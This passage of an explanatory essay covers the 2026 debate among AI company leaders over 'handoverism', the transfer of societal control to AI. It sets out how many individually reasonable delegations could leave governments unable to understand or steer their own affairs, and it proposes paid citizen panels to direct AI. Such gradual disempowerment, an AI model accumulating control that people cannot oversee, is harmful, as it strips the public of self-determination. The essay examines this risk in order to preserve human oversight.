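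Anthropic's rivals had already defended human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea."

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favors letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender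 human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's disavowal of AI handoverism. Mowshowitz (*Being Against Handoverism*, 2026) finds it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, while Williams (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026) thinks Amodei's writing and the statements of other Anthropic leaders point the other way. Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that no AI company has a workable alternative to handover. The only alternative Mowshowitz knows of that isn't at least as bad as handover is not building superintelligence.

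Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task but less clear for thousands of them. A government might let AI draft its budget, forecast the effects and choose the contractors. Each decision to delegate could be right, but together they could lead to a result that nobody would have chosen, as in the switching example. Officials might be unable to explain what their own government was doing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

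Directing AI could be the last role in which society needs people, because it doesn't require them to be better than machines at anything. A couple who hire an architect can't design a house, but they know they want a garden. People would have little left to direct if the AI worked out everyone's considered judgment for itself. If it acted on collective decisions instead, people would need to keep making them and to understand the options well enough to choose.

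Deciding what AI should do could be paid work, as jury service usually is. If each of roughly 260 million American adults spent two weeks a year on a paid panel that made these decisions for a hospital, a school district or a national park, the work would equal about 10 million full-time jobs, or around 6 percent of today's total. It would be meaningful if the panels' decisions could go either way, but if they always approved what the AI recommended, the pay would amount to a basic income that required attendance.
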